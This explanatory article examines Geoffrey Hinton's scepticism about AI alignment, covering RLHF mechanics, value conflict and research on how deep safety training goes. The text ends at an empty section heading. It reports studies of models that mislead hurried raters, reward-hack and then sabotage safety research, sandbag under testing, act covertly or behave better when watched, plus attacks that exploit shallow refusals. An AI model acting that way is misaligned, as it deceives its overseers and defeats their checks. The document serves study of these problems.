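# Geoffrey Hinton's skepticism about AI alignment

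## What does Hinton doubt about alignment?

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, helped found the research on neural networks that underlies modern artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple simulated neurons. Since 2023 Hinton has warned that such systems may become more intelligent than people and take control from them. The usual answer to that worry is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. Hinton wants much more work on the problem, but he doubts that aligning AI with human values is a clear goal or that present methods can reach it.

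Hinton's standing comes from his work on neural networks. He did fundamental research on back-propagation, the procedure that traces an error in a network's output back through its connections and works out how to change each one. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Today's language models still learn by back-propagation, so what training does to a network is within his expertise. His authority on the risks is weaker. In a late 2023 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself a "latecomer" to worrying about them. In 2016 he expected AI to replace most radiologists within five years, and he has since admitted to being off by roughly a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we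 creating alien beings?* (2025).

### Two senses of alignment

Alignment can refer to two aims. Intent alignment, the narrower aim, means that the AI tries to do what its user or operator wants. Value alignment means that the AI acts on human values, which raises the question of whose values to use.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, retells Hinton's example of what the narrower aim, intent alignment, involves. Someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one works out that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in, so probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them. More intelligence clears up the misunderstanding, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will act on what the person meant, which intent alignment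 also requires.

Intent alignment can also succeed completely and still lead to terrible harm. In the 2023 interview, Hinton imagined Vladimir Putin giving an autonomous weapon the goal of killing Ukrainians. A weapon that reliably did so would be doing what its operator wanted, but few people would call it aligned with human values.

In the same interview, Hinton described the alignment problem as whether people can give AI systems goals such that the systems do useful things for us and "never ever want to take over". This definition doesn't fit either sense neatly. Doing useful things is close to intent alignment, but the ban on takeover limits what the system wants, whatever its operator asks for. The ban also requires very little agreement about ethics, since people who disagree about abortion or taxes can still agree that they don't want machines in charge. So conflict between people's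 values, which Hinton now raises as an objection, is a much bigger problem for full value alignment than for the problem as he posed it in 2023.

### Three separate claims

Hinton's doubts come down to these claims:

- Human values conflict, so the question "aligned with whom?" has no clear answer.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model toward answers that people rate highly, is a paint job over a flawed system.
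- Nobody knows how to make AI reliably benevolent.

Hinton's claim about values is about what AI should be aligned with, his claim about RLHF is about how to align it, and his claim about benevolence is about what is currently known. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Someone can share one of Hinton's doubts about alignment without sharing the others. If people's values conflict but RLHF works very well, a company that trains a model this way instils the values of whichever raters it hired, and everyone with other values has reason to object. Someone else could think that RLHF changes a model only superficially, but that people agree on enough (no killing, no seizing of power) to give AI a usable target, and that some other kind of training would hit it. That person could think Hinton wrong about everything except RLHF. A third person could think that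 people agree on enough and that RLHF changes a model quite deeply, and still say that nobody knows whether the result would survive in a system far more intelligent than its trainers.

The claims do bear on each other. RLHF is a leading method in practice, so proof that it fails would make it more likely that nobody knows how to build benevolent AI. If someone discovered how to build it, the conflict of values would become more pressing, because the AI would then act on the values chosen for it.

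Hinton's doubts also apply differently to the two senses of alignment. Conflict between people's values is a problem for value alignment but mostly not for intent alignment, where naming the operator settles whose wishes count, though people may then argue over who gets to be the operator. The objection to RLHF applies to both, since developers use the same training to make models follow instructions and behave decently. The last claim, about benevolence, would hold even if engineers solved intent alignment, because benevolence requires more than obedience.

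### How the view developed

For most of his career, Hinton thought there was plenty of time. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for *The New Yorker*, told WNYC Studios that Hinton had expected machines like today's to be perhaps a hundred years away. Hinton changed his mind after comparing brains with computers. Ten thousand copies of one neural network can each study different data, then share what they have learned by exchanging changes to their connection strengths. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might already be as good as human intelligence and was much better at sharing knowledge.

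In May 2023 Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow, citing his age and his change of mind. At a conference that week, Brown reported, he said he was "sounding the alarm". He wanted some way to make sure that AI smarter than people would still do things that benefit them, but said he had no simple solution to push. In the interview with Rothman later that year, he defined the alignment problem and said, "Nobody knows how to do that." He called it both a technical problem and a governance problem, and agreed with Rothman that even if a law banned AI that could go wrong, nobody would know how to comply with it. He thought climate change was an easier case because people at least know what a solution looks like. He said he had no advice on AI, but urged smart young people to think hard about whether anyone could prevent an AI from ever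 wanting to take over.

*Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) describes an event in the summer of 2025 where Hinton lectured on whether AI could outmanoeuvre people. By that summer he had some advice. On 9 July he spoke by video link with the journalist Nicholas Thompson and called for international research institutes devoted to training AI to be benevolent. Thompson raised the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that AI would turn against people only if someone designed bad intentions into it. Hinton disagreed, saying that a system that can set its own subgoals may arrive at bad ones unaided. He has since suggested that developers build AI to care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

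Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private, bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September 2026, with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Cotra had investigated a July attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In an interview with *The Atlantic* the following week, he said the comparison that had worked on the senators was with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe. He also repeated his complaint about current systems, saying that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them, as Ma quotes him.

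Hinton most recently stated his worry in full at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety held in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he saw "the central difficulty" as the gap between being intelligent and wanting what people want. He added that a system can learn to produce answers that people like without pursuing the goals they intended, which is the objection to RLHF applied directly to intent alignment.

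The 2026 Hinton Lectures were the third, though Field calls them the inaugural lectures and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, calls them the second annual ones. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley gave the first on 28 and 29 October 2024 (Global Risk Institute, *AI RISING*, 2024), and the researcher Owain Evans lists the 2025 series on a page of slides and videos (*Hinton Lectures 2025*, 2025). Hinton hosts the lectures, and others give them. The 2026 lecturer was Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF at OpenAI. Hinton's part in the programme was to introduce the first evening and join a conversation on the last (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Christiano, rather than Hinton, made the forecast reported in the news, of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

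### How likely Hinton thinks disaster is

Hinton puts the risk of catastrophe for humanity at about 20% in the next 20 years, though he calls all such numbers "just gut feelings" and says there is no really good way to estimate them. When Thompson asked in their July 2025 conversation whether that earlier estimate was right, Hinton replied, "More or less, yes." They agreed this meant a 20% chance of losing everyone, not the loss of a fifth of humanity.

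Hinton gave a newer figure on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning that AI had a better than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Business Insider* story, Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable, repeated that nobody knows how to calculate the risk, and said it would be silly to put it at only 1%. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it was perhaps ten or less.

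Going from 20% to 10% looks like growing calmer, but the periods differ. If the risk were the same every year, 20% over 20 years would come to $1 - 0.8^{1/20} \approx 1.1\%$ a year, and 10% over ten years to $1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 1.05\%$. These are practically the same number. (Hinton presumably doesn't think the risk is constant, since the danger he describes begins when AI overtakes people, and gut feelings won't bear much arithmetic anyway.)

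On 21 October, *El País* published *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview with a headline in which Hinton says he is "not a doomer" and puts the chance that AI will destroy us at 1%. He had dismissed that same number six weeks earlier. A risk of 1% *per year* would fit his other estimates, but the headline gives no period. In November he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. The 1% is probably better treated as an unexplained outlier than as a change of mind.

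In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Hinton for putting a number on the risk from AI, calling his usual range of 10% to 20% "not grounded on science". Hinton had already conceded most of this. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. His argument holds even if the number is well off, since a 5% chance would also keep most people off the bus. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because a passenger can refuse to board, whereas Hinton has said since 2023 that competition between companies and between countries will keep AI development going.

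Hinton does not say that safety work is pointless. "Nobody knows how" describes the present, and he has not argued that a solution is impossible. *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* (WhatsYourTech.ca, 2024) reports that he called himself a "worried pessimist" at the time of the first Hinton Lectures, yet he helped to found both the lectures and the AI Safety Foundation, which hosts them. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he said that people could still do many things to prevent the worst, but complained that they are not trying nearly hard enough to work out how to share the planet with a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

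### Reading a spoken record

Hinton has made his case in talks, interviews and remarks to reporters, not in a paper that defines its terms and works through the steps, so his exact words are sometimes hard to establish. Digital Watch's transcript puts several of Hinton's answers under Thompson's name and some of Thompson's questions under Hinton's. The *Newsnight* remarks above were translated from English into Chinese and back, so the sense is probably right but the wording isn't his. Reporters also add their own interpretations. Kennedy puts Hinton in the "slow it down, fast" camp, which is Kennedy's phrase, while Ma reports him saying two months earlier that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not like its brakes. Hinton may believe both.

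It therefore makes sense to put little weight on any single number or phrase and more on what Hinton has kept saying for years. By that standard, his most secure claim is that nobody knows how to make AI safe, which he said in 2023 and was still saying in Toronto in November 2026. His remark about paint needs more care because it is a metaphor. Evidence can count for or against it only once someone has said what the paint is, what lies underneath, and what would show that the paint had changed what lies underneath.

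## Is training on human feedback only a paint job?

In Hinton's metaphor, the paint is RLHF, and underneath it is a language model that has learned to predict text. RLHF adjusts the same connection strengths that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate layer as paint does. Several researchers have tested how deep this change goes.

### How RLHF works

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous quantity of text. At every point in the text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and back-propagation then adjusts its connections to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In October 2025 Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart, on *The Weekly Show*, that most of a model's learning happens at this stage. A pretrained model can fluently continue almost any text, including a racist rant.

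McGill University's *More on Large Language Models and RLHF*, a set of lecture slides, groups pretraining with a shorter period of imitation, in which the model copies good answers that people have written. Then people compare answers. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

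$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only gaps matter, so a score of 5 means that people would probably prefer the answer to one scoring 4, not that the answer is good.

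The last phase is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this phase (the pretrained model, usually after the period of imitation). $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible solution has a simple form:

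$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, ideal RLHF takes the answers that the earlier model might have given and changes how likely each one is. Suppose the earlier model gives a bad answer 99% of the time and a good one 1% of the time, and the good answer scores 5 points higher. With $\beta = 1$ the good answer's share rises to 60%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to about 99.5%, and the bad answer still turns up about once in 220 tries. (Real training only approximates this.)

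Developers can't simply make $\beta$ tiny, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in 2024. He explained that developers can't run RLHF for very long because the language model soon learns to game the reward model. So a large $\beta$ preserves more of the old model's faults, while a small one lets the new model drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

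### What Hinton said about it

Hinton's remark that RLHF is a paint job on a rusty car dates from 19 April 2025 at the latest, the date of an archived page reporting it on OfficeChai, a website that repackages remarks from interviews elsewhere. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) cites the page and quotes him calling the method "a pile of crap". He also compared it to writing a huge program full of bugs and then trying to plug the holes one at a time, when good engineers design software to come with some guarantees. OfficeChai's account is secondhand, so the exact wording and the occasion are less certain than the gist. He had already spoken of guarantees in February 2025, without the paint-job comparison, when he described the good outcome in Tech Stuff's *Denial Isn't the Answer w/ Geoffrey Hinton* (2025) as one where people find a way to guarantee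 that AI will never try to take control.

His remarks to Stewart that October were gentler. He compared training on raters' verdicts to training a dog to behave nicely, and called the shaping "fairly superficial" because someone else can later take the same model and shape it differently. Field reports that Hinton and Paul Christiano described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure" at the November 2026 lectures. Field attributes the phrase to both of them, so it may be Christiano's. Aydin and colleagues quote Christiano making a similar criticism, calling his own invention "obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models".

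If RLHF is a band-aid, it does some good, which Hinton had not granted when he called it a pile of crap. He makes three complaints that need separate answers: that RLHF patches faults without giving guarantees, that it changes the model only shallowly, and that it rewards answers people approve of rather than making the model pursue the goals they intended.

### Patches and guarantees

Hinton is right that RLHF comes with no guarantees. In the worked example above, training made the bad answer rare but not impossible. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Yotam Wolf and colleagues (2024) proved, within a mathematical model of alignment, that if training makes a behaviour less likely but doesn't remove it, some prompt will bring it out.

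But the same complaint applies to every large neural network. Hinton explained to Stewart that programmers write only the rule for adjusting the connections, and what the network knows comes from the data. No one can check billions of learned connections against a specification the way an engineer checks code, and methods for proving things about networks work only for small networks or narrow properties. If the lack of guarantees makes RLHF worthless, it also makes every other way of training a neural network worthless, including whatever would instil the benevolence Hinton hopes for.

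His Food and Drug Administration comparison suggests a more achievable standard, since regulators ask for trials of a drug rather than a proof that it is safe. This standard is reasonable for today's models, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a model, unlike a drug, may be able to tell that it is being tested. Hinton told Stewart that AI systems already pretend to be less capable when people test them.

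The picture of plugging holes one at a time is less fair. A reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, so what it learns from rated answers carries over to others. Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are mostly connection strengths.) The trained models also followed instructions in languages other than English, which patching single bugs would not achieve, since those languages hardly appeared in the feedback data.

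### How deep the change goes

The best evidence for Hinton's word "superficial" comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024). The paper used 330 harmful requests to compare two small chat models, versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with the pretrained models they were built from. About 96% of the Llama chat model's refusals opened with one of two stock phrases, such as "I cannot". The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, could already refuse when given a similar opening to continue. It gave harmful answers about 69% of the time without the opening, and about 2% of the time when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

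The team then measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the pretrained model's at each token of harmful answers. Nearly all the difference was in the first few tokens. They also showed that several known ways of defeating safeguards exploit this.

A small change in a model's outputs can reflect a deep change in its aims. A reformed forger has the same handwriting as before, and differs from other forgers in one decision, made before writing anything. I think this is a good reply to anyone who only counts changed words, but it doesn't explain these models' behavior. Qi and colleagues looked at the two models partway through harmful answers, where a model that had really given up harm should stop, and found that they behaved almost alike.

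As a remedy, they trained the Llama chat model on examples in which an answer starts badly and then breaks off into a refusal. This cut the success rate of one class of attacks from around half to under 5%, but made the model slightly less useful in general. Another class still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. The original training was shallow partly because the developers' examples had never included a model recovering from a bad start, and better examples made the change deeper.

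Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) found something closer to a paint job in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to avoid toxic language, using a variant of RLHF that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The parts of the network that promote toxic words survived almost unchanged, and the model learned to bypass them.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2025) found that further training tends to return an aligned model to its pretrained behaviour, and that this effect is stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. That supports Hinton's point that others can easily redo the shaping. How much this matters in practice also depends on who can retrain the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, but a company can refuse to let customers retrain a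 private one.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. That shouldn't happen if fine-tuning could only touch the surface. The team, led by Owain Evans, who gave the 2025 Hinton Lectures, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant slipped security flaws into its code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The team then asked the model open questions unrelated to code.

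On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Some of the answers praised dictators or gave malicious advice, which Evans described as "very obviously unethical" in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*. Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the change depended on examples that showed an assistant secretly harming the person it was helping.

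GPT-4o had been through OpenAI's safety training, and a few thousand examples on an unrelated subject were enough to undo some of it, which supports Hinton's view that such training is like a coat of paint. But the same examples also changed the model's answers about dictators, so fine-tuning must affect something general. This counts against Hinton, because a small amount of good training might then have equally broad effects.

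Fine-tuning can change more than a model's surface, at least as a repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that they linked to a "toxic persona". The pattern is strongest on text that quotes morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

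Hinton had given Stewart an explanation that fits these results fairly well. To predict the next word of any document, he said, a model has to be able to adopt the personality of whoever wrote it, so it must be able to adopt any personality. On this account, the model contains many possible characters rather than one rusty car under the paint. Fine-tuning selects one character, and the others are still there. The selection would then be superficial in the sense that it doesn't last long under further training, but it would still affect much of the model's behaviour.

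### Approved answers and intended goals

Stewart suggested to Hinton that models don't care whether what they do is good or bad. Hinton disagreed, saying that models are no longer neutral after training on human feedback, because they try to do whatever the feedback rewarded. He worries that a model may end up trying only to win approval. Such a model will behave the same as one that tries to help as long as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones, but differently when the rater can't.

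Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested such a case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems, before and after RLHF. The training didn't make the model better at either task, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but its reward came from judges who had little time. Field reports that Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The problem Wen and colleagues measured would presumably get worse as the gap in intelligence grows.

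The clearest example of a paint job is probably an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic actually uses. The model learned to cheat, and also began doing things nobody had trained it to do, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. After RLHF with ordinary chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

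Anyone who had tested only the chat behaviour would have passed this model. But the team also found repairs that worked. One was more varied RLHF, covering more than chat. Another was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated on the tests, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because cheating with permission doesn't imply a bad character. Similarly, in Betley and colleagues' study, training on insecure code didn't cause wider misbehaviour if the user in the training examples had asked for it.

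### What developers now add

Safety training now involves more than RLHF, so a criticism of RLHF alone covers less of what companies do than it did in 2022. That year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced training on written principles in *Constitutional AI*. The model uses the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers, and an AI then makes many of the comparisons that human raters used to make. This makes the standard explicit and the feedback cheaper. But the model is still trained to produce answers that a judge approves, so the gap between approved answers and intended goals remains.

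Other methods train a model on the reasons for a rule. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught models to recall the text of a safety policy and reason about how it applies before answering. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) used this method to train OpenAI's o3 on principles against acting covertly, then tested it in situations quite unlike the training ones. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. A paint job shouldn't carry over so well to unfamiliar situations. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and the team found that models behave better when they think they are, which may explain some of the improvement.

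Changing the pretraining data is the most direct answer to Hinton's rusty car comparison, because it shapes the underlying model. Aydin and colleagues argue for doing this thoroughly, by rewriting training text as the experiences of a single narrator who learns values along with facts. They offer this as a suggestion and report no experiments. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI behaves. Adding text in which AI behaves well cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding text about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened these differences but didn't erase them. The models were small, and choosing well in a written scenario is easier than behaving well over a long task, but this is fairly direct evidence that pretraining can instill values before any training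 on human feedback.

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

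## If people disagree, whose values should AI follow?

Even if training could change a model all the way down, developers would still have to decide what to train it towards. The usual answer is "human values". Hinton objects that people's values conflict, and has compared asking for AI aligned with human values to asking for a line parallel to two lines that are perpendicular to each other. (This is a paraphrase, and the date and occasion of the remark are uncertain.)

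### What the comparison proves

If each person's values are drawn as an arrow pointing towards the kind of world that person wants, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how well those two people agree. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Let Ann's arrow be (1,0) and Bob's (0,1). No arrow is parallel to both, so Hinton is right about that. But the arrow halfway between them, (1,1), has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. Now suppose that Ann and Bob also share a concern, such as not dying in a pandemic, and that each gives it twice the weight of their private one. Their arrows become (1,0,2) and (0,1,2), the best even-handed compromise is (1,1,4), and its cosine with Ann's arrow is

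$$\frac{(1,1,4)\cdot(1,0,2)}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.95$$

Bob's is the same. So the comparison shows that an AI can't fully agree with everyone, but a tolerable compromise may still be possible. How strong the comparison is depends on how much people's values overlap.

This matters more as the number of people grows. Suppose a hundred people each have a private concern at right angles to everyone else's. If they share nothing, the best compromise has a cosine of only 0.1 with each person's values. If they all share a concern with twice the weight of their private ones, the cosine is still about 0.90.

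In one way the comparison understates how much human values conflict. Perpendicular arrows describe people who are indifferent to each other's aims, and with enough resources both could get what they want. People who disagree about abortion are more like (1,0) and (−1,0), where any gain for one is a loss for the other. Without arrowheads, these two are parallel lines, so they would count as agreeing under the comparison. If both sides also give heavy weight to a shared concern, a compromise can still have a cosine of 0.89 with each side's values, but only if it leaves the disputed question alone, which an AI can't always do.

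A cosine of 0.95 may also be too low if a very powerful AI pursues the compromise as hard as it can. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that extreme pursuit of a slightly wrong goal would produce a future worth almost nothing. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether this argument applies to other people's values as well as an AI's. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include replaying a single perfect experience forever and living inside a machine that simulates happiness. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such things. On a strict reading of Yudkowsky's argument, they would be as dangerous to his values as a badly built AI.

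Carlsmith doesn't believe this about most people. He thinks many of them would do far better with such power than an AI with an arbitrary goal would. But the worry is a reason not to hand the whole future to any single set of values, including a compromise that everyone finds tolerable today.

### How RLHF settles a disagreement

RLHF already combines the preferences of people who disagree, though nobody designed it as a voting system. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 60 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's, and training then favours A for everyone, including users who would have preferred B.

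How strongly training favors the majority's answer depends on $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If that model was equally likely to give either answer, ideal training with $\beta = 1$ produces a model that gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives A about 98% of the time, so the 40% of raters who prefer the other answer get it about once in 60 tries.

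The same gap of 0.41 would result if all 100 raters were torn and each chose A 60% of the time. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater. The score also doesn't reflect how much people care. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and the other 40 find it insulting, the gap is still 0.41.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with more answers, training in effect applies a Borda count when raters differ in ways that aren't in the reward model's input. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it.

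The Borda count can overrule a majority. Add a third answer, C, and suppose that 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C while 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons between each pair would also score B highest. This is arguably a decent result, since B is nobody's last choice. But without C, which nobody ranks first, A would win. So developers can change the winner by choosing which answers the raters see.

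Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide spread indicates disagreement. Developers would then at least know when they are overruling someone, though they would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Operators and shared interests

Developers also choose the raters and write their instructions. Jon Stewart raised this with Hinton in October 2025, citing Elon Musk's retraining of his chatbot Grok because he found it too "woke". Hinton replied that "what you reinforce is in the control of the operators" (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). If the operators dislike the pronouns a chatbot uses, he said, they mark them as bad and the model learns not to use them.

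In the same interview Hinton said that rival operators agree on not wanting AI to take over. If China found out how to make a very smart AI that doesn't want to take over, he said, it would happily tell every other country, because it doesn't want AI taking over in the United States either. He expected no such cooperation on making AI smarter. Nor did he expect countries to cooperate on protecting elections from AI, since they interfere in each other's elections. That July, on One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he had cited as a precedent the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

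Hinton himself says that governments that agree on little else share a large concern about an AI takeover. A compromise could build on that concern, which limits what his comparison of conflicting values to perpendicular lines can prove. But the shared concern puts almost no limit on what operators can do with their control over AI. A government can sincerely oppose an AI takeover and still want AI that censors its critics and wins its wars.

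The governments share an interest more than a value. Carlsmith points out that two egoists can have the same kind of values and still conflict, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Governments, by contrast, have different values, but an AI takeover would be a disaster for all of them. They can cooperate on that basis without changing their minds about ethics, but only against dangers that threaten everyone at once.

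There are two reasons to think Hinton is too optimistic even about those. A country will share a safety method freely only if it doesn't also help rivals build better AI, but RLHF made models both better behaved and much more useful. Governments also have to agree the danger is real. In a June 2025 interview on *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said he has "almost no shared reality" with people who watch Fox News. He thought the world needed a working world government run by thoughtful people but didn't have one.

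### Doing what one person wants

The simplest answer to "aligned with whom?" is to name someone. That is enough for intent alignment, and it means developers don't have to work out what humanity wants.

OpenAI gives a version of this answer in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Earlier versions used a chain of command that put OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the other four are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, but only within limits it sets and in ways that humans can oversee.

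An order of priority like this is useful because a model can follow it when a user and OpenAI disagree, without the two having to agree first. OpenAI could still have put the limits in the wrong place. Hinton's remark about operators fully applies here, though outsiders can at least see and dispute the order because it is published.

The Model Spec treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the best evidence of what that person values. The qualifier "ordinarily" matters because individuals also have conflicting wants. *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), by Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, describes a person as a set of parts that want different things, plus a procedure that turns those wants into action. An AI could follow the result of that procedure, which is roughly what the person asks for, or it could try to satisfy the parts directly.

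An AI can go wrong either by following people's requests or by following what they would want after reflection. If someone asks for help being more productive at work, the AI might make them care less about friends, family and sport. If someone else asks for a nice holiday destination for a couple, the AI might work out that this person would want to break up after enough reflection, and book somewhere horrible to provoke the fight that ends the relationship.

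Kulveit and Hadshar also reinterpret a notorious conversation in which Microsoft's Sydney chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably didn't want to leave her, but he did want a gripping story, so Sydney could be called aligned with him for providing one. This reading is too generous, because Sydney probably wasn't trying to give him a story. But it illustrates their point well that unless developers decide which of a person's wants count, they can describe almost any behaviour as aligned.

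So Ann and Bob could be two parts of one person, and the geometry would be the same. In practice the problem is much smaller, because most requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, involve no inner conflict, and the AI can usually ask when one does. The problem is harder when an assistant advises someone for years and can gradually change what they want. People's values also change without AI. Carlsmith notes that reading a book or falling in love can change them, so someone with strict enough standards would trust only the person they are at this moment. He offers this as a warning about where strict standards lead.

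Hinton raised the more serious objection in 2023 with his example of Putin's autonomous weapon. If every AI faithfully serves its own operator, AIs will carry on people's conflicts, probably more effectively than people do.

### Fair principles

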